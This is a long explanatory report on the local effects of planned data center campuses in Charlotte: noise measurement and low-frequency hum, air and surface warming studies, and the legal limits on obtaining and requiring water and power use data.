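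PowerHouse's developer plans to get its main power from the grid and has announced no gas turbines, though a late connection could change that. Duke's 57 diesel engines in Richmond County will power Amazon's campus until it connects to the grid, as the turbines do in Southaven. The state requires Duke to retire the engines within a year of starting them.

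## Noise and heat near data centers

WSOC-TV and WHQR reported that residents brought up noise and heat at the May 26 hearing, but neither outlet reported any decibel or temperature figures from them. The City of Charlotte's June 1 summary of the hearing has none either.

Measurements elsewhere partly support both complaints. Near Virginia data centers that had drawn noise complaints, readings ranged from 40 to 59 dBA, which neighbors can hear but is usually within local limits. Around four data centers in the Phoenix area, air downwind averaged 1.3 to 1.6°F warmer than air upwind.

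### Decibels and distance

The decibel scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, and an increase of 20 means 100 times. Most people hear a 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling of loudness. Placing a second identical fan beside the first doubles the sound power, which adds only 3 decibels.

In the open, the sound level from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance from it doubles, because the same power spreads over four times the area.

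In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, ten cooling units stand beside a data center, and each produces 65 dBA at 50 feet. A house 800 feet away is four doublings of that distance, so the sound from each unit is 24 decibels quieter there, or 41 dBA. Ten units produce ten times the sound power of one, which adds 10 decibels and brings the total at the house to 51 dBA.

| Distance from the row | One unit | Ten units |
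|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | 53 dBA | 63 dBA |
| 400 feet | 47 dBA | 57 dBA |
| 800 feet | 41 dBA | 51 dBA |
| 1,600 feet | 35 dBA | 45 dBA |

The ten units would meet a 55 dBA limit at about 500 feet, and a hundred units would meet it at nearly 1,600 feet. A wall or hill in between would lower the noise, but reflections off a neighboring building could raise it. The sound also falls by less than 6 decibels per doubling of distance very close to a long row of units.

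A decibel figure therefore means little without the distance from the source. The Lysander petition stated that data center noise often exceeds 80 decibels, and the City of Linn Valley, Kansas, has addressed a viral claim of "96 decibels, 24 hours a day". In the example, a single unit would reach 80 dBA about 9 feet away, so a figure like that can be accurate beside the machine but 30 or 40 decibels too high for the nearest house.

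### What makes the noise

Most of the steady noise comes from cooling equipment, such as fans and chillers, which runs day and night. Backup generators add noise during tests and outages. The City of Charlotte names both sources in its August slides and says noise varies with a site's design and surroundings.

A data center's cooling system affects its noise as well as its water use. Dry cooling has to move a lot of air, so a campus that switched to it to save water could need more fans. PowerHouse's developer hasn't published a cooling design, so no one can estimate the campus's noise in advance.

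Neighbors will hear construction first. According to JLARC, each data center building takes about 12 to 18 months to construct, and a large campus can take up to seven years.

### Readings from Virginia

JLARC reviewed sound measurements that local staff had taken after residents complained. The readings ranged from 40 to 59 dBA and were typically below the residential limits of 55 or 60 decibels in Loudoun, Prince William and Fairfax counties. They include traffic and all other sound at the location, so the data centers' own contribution was lower, in some cases perhaps much lower. JLARC does not report how far from the data centers the readings were taken.

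At least 15 data center sites in Virginia, or 10 percent of those in operation, appear to have made noise that neighbors consider a problem. That share understates the risk for sites close to homes. About 29 percent of the state's data center properties are within 200 feet of residential zoning, which would be roughly 44 sites. JLARC doesn't report how many of the 15 problem sites were among them. If all 15 were, about a third of the sites that close to homes would have a noise problem. That is the highest share JLARC's count supports, though the count is a minimum.

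Residents described a constant drone or hum, like a home air conditioner on an industrial scale, that some could hear indoors. Some told JLARC that it caused migraines or disrupted their sleep. JLARC didn't test whether the noise caused these problems, but it found that the sound wasn't loud enough to damage hearing.

Efforts to reduce the noise took years in two neighborhoods. Residents of Great Oak, in Prince William County, complained to police in May 2022, and some were still dissatisfied in October 2024. In Loudoun's Brook Haven neighborhood, residents contacted the county in 2021, and the data center finished an attempted fix in November 2023. Residents of both neighborhoods noticed an improvement. Companies told JLARC that reducing noise after a building opens can be difficult and expensive, which is why many now model the sound beforehand.

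### How a hum can pass a dBA limit

People hear low-pitched sounds less well than those in the middle of the range, and A-weighting adjusts for this by subtracting from the low frequencies. The subtraction is about 39 decibels at 31.5 hertz, a very deep hum, as Tommy Turner (2026), in *The thousand-dollar line*, a commentary on Virginia's noise rules, points out. (Zachary Turner, who covered the Charlotte hearings for WFAE, is a different writer.)

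*Noise Analysis for PW County Data Centers* (Lyver, 2024), a briefing to an advisory group in Prince William County, Virginia, lists tones of 140, 730 and 1,200 hertz at the Tanner Way data center. A-weighting subtracts about 15 decibels from the 140-hertz tone and hardly changes the other two. A 65-decibel tone at 140 hertz would therefore read about 50 dBA and pass a 55 dBA limit. On the C-weighted scale, which keeps most of the low frequencies, it would read about 65 dBC.

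A dBA meter gives less weight to deep sounds, but the ear is also less sensitive to them, and two of the three Tanner Way tones are in the range where dBA works well. Tommy Turner's statement that a dBA meter removes most of what people are calling about is therefore too strong as a general rule. However, a single dBA limit doesn't account for whether a sound is a pure tone or whether it ever stops. Low frequencies also pass through walls more easily than high ones, so a hum can be the main sound left indoors at night.

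Residents of Jerome Township, Ohio, complained about an "industrial buzz" from Amazon's data centers there. WYSU's *Jerome Township puts pause on new data center development for nine months* reports that Trustee Wezlynn Davis said the buzz might comply with noise limits "according to the way that the noise is measured" but that residents could not tolerate it. Amazon said it had spent millions of dollars to reduce noise.

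JLARC suggested that localities add a second noise limit, for example in C-weighted decibels. Virginia's two largest data center counties have considered going further. According to Tommy Turner, Loudoun County staff estimated in 2016 that regulating tonal noise would cost $1,000 for software and training, but warned that it could put the county at a "competitive disadvantage" in attracting data centers. The county didn't adopt the rule.

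Prince William County's consultants recommended separate limits for nine frequency bands, down to 31.5 hertz. The county raised every limit by 6 decibels, which allows four times the sound power, and later made all of them advisory. Of the 73 Virginia noise rules that Turner reviewed, 40 set no decibel limit and only eight mentioned tonal sound.

### Charlotte's noise rules

The City of Charlotte's *Noise Ordinances* summarizes a two-part test in which sound must exceed "specified limits" and also be unreasonably loud and disturbing by a reasonable person's standard, given the day and time. The summary doesn't list the limits. The city's code specified A-weighted measurements as early as the City of Charlotte (1997) edition, so measurements may understate a deep hum in Charlotte, as they do in Virginia.

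The clearest local threshold for machinery noise is in a county rule for unincorporated areas, which the City of Charlotte has posted online. Under the rule, mechanical noise above 60 dBA at the nearest complainant's property line is probable cause for a violation. The rule doesn't apply inside the city limits, but it is a useful comparison because every reading in JLARC's range would comply with it.

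Police can fine a violator $100. They can also label a repeat violator a "chronic noise producer", who must then follow a mitigation plan or face $1,000 in civil penalties and court action. In unusual cases, such as a business right next to homes, they can apply the label even if the sound is within the decibel limits. That could help residents bothered by a hum that passes a dBA test. But the city describes the ordinance as covering outdoor amplification and music at commercial establishments, so it's unclear whether police could use the label against a data center's chillers.

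Staff also told the council in August that the ordinance has extra restrictions near schools, houses of worship and medical facilities. Those appear to be the council's ban on amplified sound, which wouldn't affect cooling fans. The ban applies within 150 feet according to WFAE's *Changes To Charlotte's Noise Ordinance Pass 8-3* and 200 feet according to REBIC.

According to the August slides, the city can update the noise ordinance and require a noise mitigation plan with each application, though it would probably need outside help to review the plans. Staff were still evaluating new wording, including wording on low-frequency "humming".

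Charlotte could put a new noise limit in its zoning ordinance or its noise ordinance, and the choice could determine whether the limit covers PowerHouse. JLARC favored zoning ordinances, partly because Virginia caps fines under noise ordinances at $500. In North Carolina, a 2024 law protecting owners' existing development rights makes it hard to apply new zoning rules to an approved campus. The noise ordinance may be the better choice because it restricts sound rather than what an owner can build, but staff's slides don't address whether it would apply to approved projects. Senate Bill 730 would require sound assessments statewide.

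### Air temperatures around Phoenix data centers

The best evidence on heat is a field study by David Sailor and two colleagues, described in Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026). From June 18 to October 25, 2025, they drove cars fitted with temperature sensors around four data centers that cool mainly with air. The smallest was a 36-megawatt building in Mesa and the largest a 169-megawatt campus in Chandler. The researchers used several cars to measure upwind and downwind temperatures at the same time, so a change in the weather couldn't cause the difference between the readings.

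The average difference was 1.3 to 1.6°F, and the largest was 4°F. The researchers detected warming up to a third of a mile from the sites' edges. The average is a better guide to what a neighbor would usually experience than the 4°F maximum, which opens the university's announcement. Sailor expects measurements in other weather to show larger effects.

Arizona State University also quotes Sailor as saying that one data center can give off more heat than 40,000 households. The comparison is plausible if it is based on electricity use. The average US home draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so 40,000 homes use about 47 megawatts, less than a third of the Chandler campus's capacity.

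PowerHouse could warm the air more than the Chandler campus does. If it ran at 300 megawatts on its peak day and used the full 1.2 million gallons of water, evaporation would carry off 32 to 43 percent of the heat. The other 170 to 205 megawatts would leave as warm air, compared with at most about 169 megawatts at Chandler. On days without evaporation, nearly all 300 megawatts would leave as warm air. But the temperature at a nearby house also depends on the wind, the height of the fans and the layout of the site, so the Phoenix results can't simply be scaled up. Evaporation also makes the air more humid, which a thermometer doesn't measure.

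### The satellite study

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger estimate, an average increase of 2°C (3.6°F), based on satellite records of land temperatures around data centers before and after they opened. According to Fortune (2026), the study covered more than 6,000 sites from 2004 to 2024 and found increases of up to about 9°C and effects as far as 6.2 miles away. WCCB Charlotte may have been referring to this study when it told local viewers, in *Data center boom linked to heat spikes in neighborhoods around them*, that data centers could raise temperatures "by several degrees".

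The satellites measured land surface temperature, the temperature of roofs, pavement, soil and treetops. On a sunny afternoon, a dark roof can be tens of degrees hotter than the air people breathe a few feet away. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) objects to using these measurements to judge heat hazard in cities.

Construction alone could also explain part of the increase. Trees shade the ground and cool it by evaporating water, so replacing woods with roofs and parking lots raises the surface temperature. The researchers left out sites in or near densely populated areas to avoid other sources of heat, according to IO+'s *AI data centers as a source of local warming*, but data centers at the remaining sites are more likely to have replaced fields or forest. Comparing data centers with new warehouses of the same size would help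 separate the effect of construction from the effect of server heat.

Server heat is unlikely to cause warming 6 miles away. Spread evenly over a circle with a 6.2-mile radius, 300 megawatts comes to about 1 watt per square meter, while midday summer sun delivers about 1,000. Other development and regional warming are likelier explanations at that distance. The estimate by Marinoni and colleagues that more than 340 million people could be affected depends on the distance used, because a circle with a radius of a third of a mile has only about 1/350 of the area of the 6.2-mile circle.

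Near a data center campus, the servers can add more heat than the sun-warmed roofs. If PowerHouse's roofs covered 1.25 million square feet, they would receive about 116 megawatts of sunlight at midday and none at night. Servers drawing 300 megawatts would release more than twice the midday amount as heat, day and night. Charlotte's August slides list both waste heat and heat-absorbing surfaces as causes of local warming, but give no figures for either.

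The Phoenix study doesn't fully separate heat from pavement and heat from cooling equipment, since air crossing a campus passes over both. At PowerHouse, researchers could measure air temperatures after the buildings are up but before tenants install servers, then again at full load. Charlotte also has a survey from July 14, 2024, according to Charlotte Heat Mappers (2026). More than 60 volunteers with mobile sensors recorded temperature and humidity along ten routes, covering 100 square miles in the early morning, afternoon and evening. The survey captured only one very hot day, so a later comparison would need similar weather. It would also need a route that passed close to the campus.

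## Charlotte's commissioned study and the data a city can obtain

The World Resources Institute, a nonprofit research organization, prepared a Data Centers Impact Report with the City of Charlotte in 2026. The city says the report outlines the known effects of data centers and what other local governments are doing about them. It says the report includes "some assessment" of environmental effects in Charlotte but doesn't directly recommend changes to the city's rules. The city's page on the report gives no figures for water, power or air pollution, and doesn't mention the 1.2 million gallons of water a day that staff cited in May. No study could check that figure against a meter before the campus opens.

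The original plan, which staff described to a council committee on June 1, was for an environmental consultant to do independent research and make recommendations during the 150-day moratorium, not only to review impacts. The city now plans to use the extension to work with a consultant on "detailed mitigation requirements and policy language", so the technical work of writing rules has yet to be done.

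The city also cited the study as a reason it needed more time. State law allows a city to extend a moratorium only if it shows good-faith efforts toward the original goals and new facts that justify the extension. In September the city said it needed longer to review WRI's research and to study possible rules on cooling and "capacity verification", according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council eyes data center moratorium extension* (2026). Deputy City Manager Alyson Craig also mentioned air pollution monitoring and noise limits, according to WFAE's *Charlotte could extend data center moratorium by nine months* (2026).

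A moratorium carries legal risk. The developer Eco Tip West sued Chatham County in April over its one-year moratorium, arguing that the county had violated state and constitutional law and that the company's project was exempt.

### Why site figures are hard to get

PowerHouse's developer may not know how much water and power the campus will use until tenants sign leases and choose their equipment. Charlotte staff told the council in August that AI and conventional cloud computing have very different cooling needs.

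Once the buildings are running, meters will record much of what residents asked about in May, but different organizations will hold the readings. Charlotte Water will know how much city water the campus takes, and Duke Energy will know how much electricity it uses. The tenants will know how much energy goes to computing and how much to cooling, which neither utility's main meter can show.

Air pollution is easier to check, because companies can't keep emissions data secret as confidential business information under the federal Clean Air Act. That is partly why researchers studying water in Virginia used air permits to estimate how much power data centers could draw. Once Mecklenburg County has PowerHouse's permit application, the list of generators in it could provide a similar check on the 300 megawatts.

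Even state officials lack basic information about data centers' water and power use. WFDD (2026) reported that the energy task force Governor Stein created in August 2025 stressed how much state regulators don't know about data centers. Proposed data centers account for roughly 75 percent of the energy demand in Duke Energy's pipeline of economic development projects, so the gap affects most of the new demand the state is planning for. The Nicholas Institute (2025), a policy center at Duke University, described a report that found a similar lack of reliable energy and water data from hyperscale companies across the industry.

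Confidentiality agreements can keep even a project's planned use from the public. Developers comparing sites often ask officials to sign them so that competitors and landowners don't learn of their plans. On May 26 Brandon Jones, the Catawba Riverkeeper, asked Charlotte to ban such agreements between developers and elected officials. No public account of the hearing shows that anyone on the council had signed one for PowerHouse or Digital Realty, but residents suspected companies of withholding information. Antoinette Mingo of University City told Axios before the hearing that neither Duke nor the builders had been "transparent as it relates to the impact on communities".

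### The fight over Google's water records in The Dalles

In 2021 The Oregonian/OregonLive, a Portland news organization, asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, for records of Google's water use. The city refused, saying the figures were a trade secret. The newsroom appealed to the county district attorney, who ordered the city to release them, and the city sued the newsroom to block the order.

The city settled in December 2022, after about 13 months, and released ten years of figures. Google was planning more data centers there at the time. The public can now follow the company's use from year to year.

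The trade secret argument had some basis, because a competitor who knew a site's monthly water use and its cooling system could estimate how much computing it was doing. But an annual total reveals much less than monthly readings, and competitors can already estimate a site's capacity from its air permits. Residents of The Dalles also had a strong interest in the figure, because they shared a water system with the company and the city was planning its future supply.

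Residents of Charlotte might find it harder to get such records. North Carolina's public records law excludes billing information held by a city utility, and defines that information broadly enough to cover any record about an individual customer. A request for PowerHouse's meter readings could therefore fail even if no one claimed a trade secret. But the law allows a city to release customer information for some purposes, such as maintaining the quality of its services.

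Charlotte Water has published one customer's water use before, for the golf course that takes its reclaimed water. The amount was small and the golf course may have agreed to its publication, but this suggests that the utility could at least ask PowerHouse for permission to publish its water use.

The records law doesn't cover Duke's customer accounts, because Duke is a private company. The state utilities commission can demand information from Duke, but it often lets utilities file customer details confidentially. Residents are therefore more likely to learn the campus's electricity use from figures its owner or tenants choose to publish.

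### What Charlotte can require

On August 3, staff sorted possible rules into those the city already had, could adopt, could not adopt and was still evaluating. The table lists the main entries from the City of Charlotte slides.

| Subject | Already in place | City can require or do | City cannot do | Under evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Impact study for large users; developers pay for upgrades | Conservation plan with an application | Require a specific cooling system | Ongoing reports of water use |
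| Energy | Incentive for certified green buildings | Conservation plan with an application | Require a specific cooling system | Terms in Senate Bill 730, a state proposal |
| Noise | Violations for sound above set limits | Mitigation plan with an application; new noise ordinance | Eliminate noise completely | Wording on low-frequency hum |
| Air | County air quality permit | Impact assessment with an application | Change air quality requirements without state or federal authorization | Fossil-fuel systems only for emergencies or testing |
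| Zoning | Setbacks, height limits, screening and tree rules | Community meetings or notices | Remove districts where data centers are now allowed, without owners' consent | New definition and rules for high-intensity sites |

Most of the new information the city can require would come with an application, so it would be a forecast and would cover only projects that still have to apply. PowerHouse and Digital Realty already have approved zoning plans, so their campuses, the two largest, might never have to submit a conservation plan. Staff said the city would probably need outside experts to review the plans, which would add to the cost of each application.

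Ongoing water reports would be more useful because they would record what a site actually used. They might also be cheap to produce, because utilities already have most of the readings. Public water systems supply 97 percent of data centers' water nationally, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). Charlotte Water has to read the meter to bill a site on city water, so the city's main problem would be publishing the figures.

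One meter would measure the site's water withdrawal. To work out consumption, the city would also need to know how much water the site returned to the sewer. To check staff's forecast for a summer day, the city would need daily readings, not just monthly bill totals.

A rule requiring the data center to report its use directly to the city might avoid the problem with billing records, but the company could still claim the figures were a trade secret. Staff didn't say in their slides whether the reports would be public or whether the rule would apply to approved projects.

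The 2024 state law on development rights limits the city's zoning options by requiring owners to agree in writing to any downzoning, according to The Charlotte Ledger's *Data center pause highlights growth debate* (2026). At the May hearing, Kasey Moraveck, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, suggested that the council create a new land use category, WHQR reported. Staff were evaluating such a change but warned that the 2024 law could prevent it from reducing what owners can already build.

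A requirement to report water use doesn't obviously reduce what anyone can build, so it may be on firmer legal ground than a smaller zoning district or a cap on a site's size. The slides include no warning about the 2024 law with the reporting proposal, but they list the proposal as under evaluation, which suggests that staff had not yet decided whether or how the city could impose it.

The September proposal to study "cooling standards" may be an attempt to work around the building code's ban on requiring a specific cooling system. For example, the city might limit how much water a site uses per megawatt and let the developer choose the equipment. Staff haven't said whether the code would allow that.

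The city has more leverage when a developer needs a rezoning. In North Carolina, a city and an owner can agree on conditions for a site, which could include publishing the site's water and power use. Charlotte could ask for this condition at American Tower's small Hood Road site. For PowerHouse, the city would probably need the owner to volunteer the data or the state to change the law.

The legislature might do that. By June staff had counted at least nine state bills on data centers, and they thought lawmakers might also revisit the 2024 law. The city can add data center regulation to its list of requests to the legislature, which may be its best way to get information on electricity.

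### Reporting rules elsewhere

Cities can require monitoring and reporting to limit data centers' effects on water, air and noise, according to a report described in Smart Cities Dive's *4 ways cities can shape data center impact*. Each state gives its cities different powers, so this general finding doesn't establish what Charlotte can do. A national World Resources Institute article on data centers also describes communities that have turned to water-use monitoring, drought planning and risk assessments for individual sites.

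The European Union has one of the broadest reporting rules. Since 2024 it has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year. PowerHouse would be 600 times that size, and even the Hood Road project would have to report. The rule helps officials plan, but the European Commission publishes totals and keeps each site's figures confidential, so residents can't learn from them what a neighboring campus uses.

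California's Assembly Bill 93 would have required a data center's owner to give the water supplier an estimate of the site's water use before applying for a business license, and to report actual use when renewing the license. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements without understanding their full effect on businesses and consumers.

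Texas passed a grid-planning law that year, Senate Bill 6. It requires new customers of 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility about their backup generators and whether they have made a similar request for power elsewhere in the state. Disclosing similar requests helps planners avoid counting the same project twice, but it doesn't show how much electricity a finished site uses.

| Place | Status | What companies must report | When | Who receives each site's figures |
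|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | In force | Energy and water use | Every year | Governments; the public sees totals |
| California, AB 93 | Vetoed in 2025 | Expected, then actual, water use | With license applications and renewals | The water supplier |
| Texas, SB 6 | Law since 2025 | Backup generators and duplicate power requests | When seeking a connection | The utility |
| North Carolina, SB 730 | Proposed | Site assessment for 100 megawatts or more | Not specified in the city's summary | Not specified in the city's summary |

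Minnesota also passed a law in 2025 that requires developers to consult the state before they apply for a permit to supply a data center with more than 100 million gallons of water a year. PowerHouse might fall below that annual threshold despite its high summer peak.

The Water Foundation, which supports moratoriums, wants companies to publicly report projected use, actual use, consumption and peak demand. None of the rules in the table requires all of that. The foundation cites an estimate that generating electricity for US data centers consumed 211 billion gallons of water in 2023. That is about twice the 2024 figure that the Catawba Nuclear Station's rate would imply, and about four times the estimate based on global proportions. The three estimates use different methods, but researchers could narrow the range if they knew where each data center was and how much power it used.

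Federal statistics don't report data centers' electricity use separately. EIA collects electricity sales from utilities and divides them among broad groups such as homes, businesses and industry, and a data center's use is counted in one of those totals.

In early 2024 EIA tried to require cryptocurrency miners, whose sites resemble data centers, to report their electricity use. The mining company Riot Platforms and a Texas trade group sued, and the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the responses it had received. The plaintiffs objected mainly to EIA's use of an emergency procedure that skipped the usual public comment period. The case shows that companies may fight a survey introduced that way, but it doesn't show that EIA lacks the power to survey data centers.

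### The arguments over secrecy and cost

Jones argued for disclosure because of drought as well as trust. Because the region's main water plan leaves out data centers, more water could be promised than the basin has in a dry year. Jones told the council that the basin was in a drought, and that utilities and other users of the Catawba follow a shared plan for cutting back when the river is low. Jones wanted large data centers to have conservation plans consistent with the shared one, and called it "hypocritical" to restrict residents while permitting facilities that could not or would not cut back.

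According to Drinkard, Jones also asked for the group behind the regional plan to model each project's effects, including the water used to generate its power. That would require both electricity and water figures, and Charlotte Water has only the water figures.

Developers have reasonable concerns about the cost of rules written for the largest sites. REBIC, which speaks for commercial real estate, argues that public debate treats data centers as a single land use despite major differences in size, power demand and effects. A detailed energy plan might be a minor expense for a 300-megawatt campus but a significant one for a 3-megawatt building. Jones also recommended a tiered approach, so the two sides may agree that requirements should depend on size.

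Reporting water use would take a large customer little work, since it could copy the total from its water bill. Secrecy is a more serious objection than cost, because companies may not want competitors to know how quickly a site is filling up or how efficiently it runs. The city could reduce that risk by publishing the figures after a delay, but residents would then not learn about heavy summer use until the summer was over.

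The industry has had a chance to make its case to the city through a 19-member focus group, which met in July to identify where the city needed more information. The published list of members includes Dan Diorio, vice president of policy at the Data Center Coalition, a trade association; Jones; and Craig Reynolds, who had spoken in favor of the moratorium in May. It also includes the chief executive of EnergyUnited, an electric cooperative, but no one from Duke Energy, AREP or Digital Realty, the companies with the most information about Charlotte's two hyperscale campuses.
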